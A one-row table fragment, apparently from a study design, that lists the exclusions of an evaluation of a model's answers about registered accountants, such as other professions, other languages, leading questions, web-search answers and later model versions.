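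| Exclusions | Accountants who aren't on the register, other professions, other languages, leading questions, answers with web search, and later versions of the model. |
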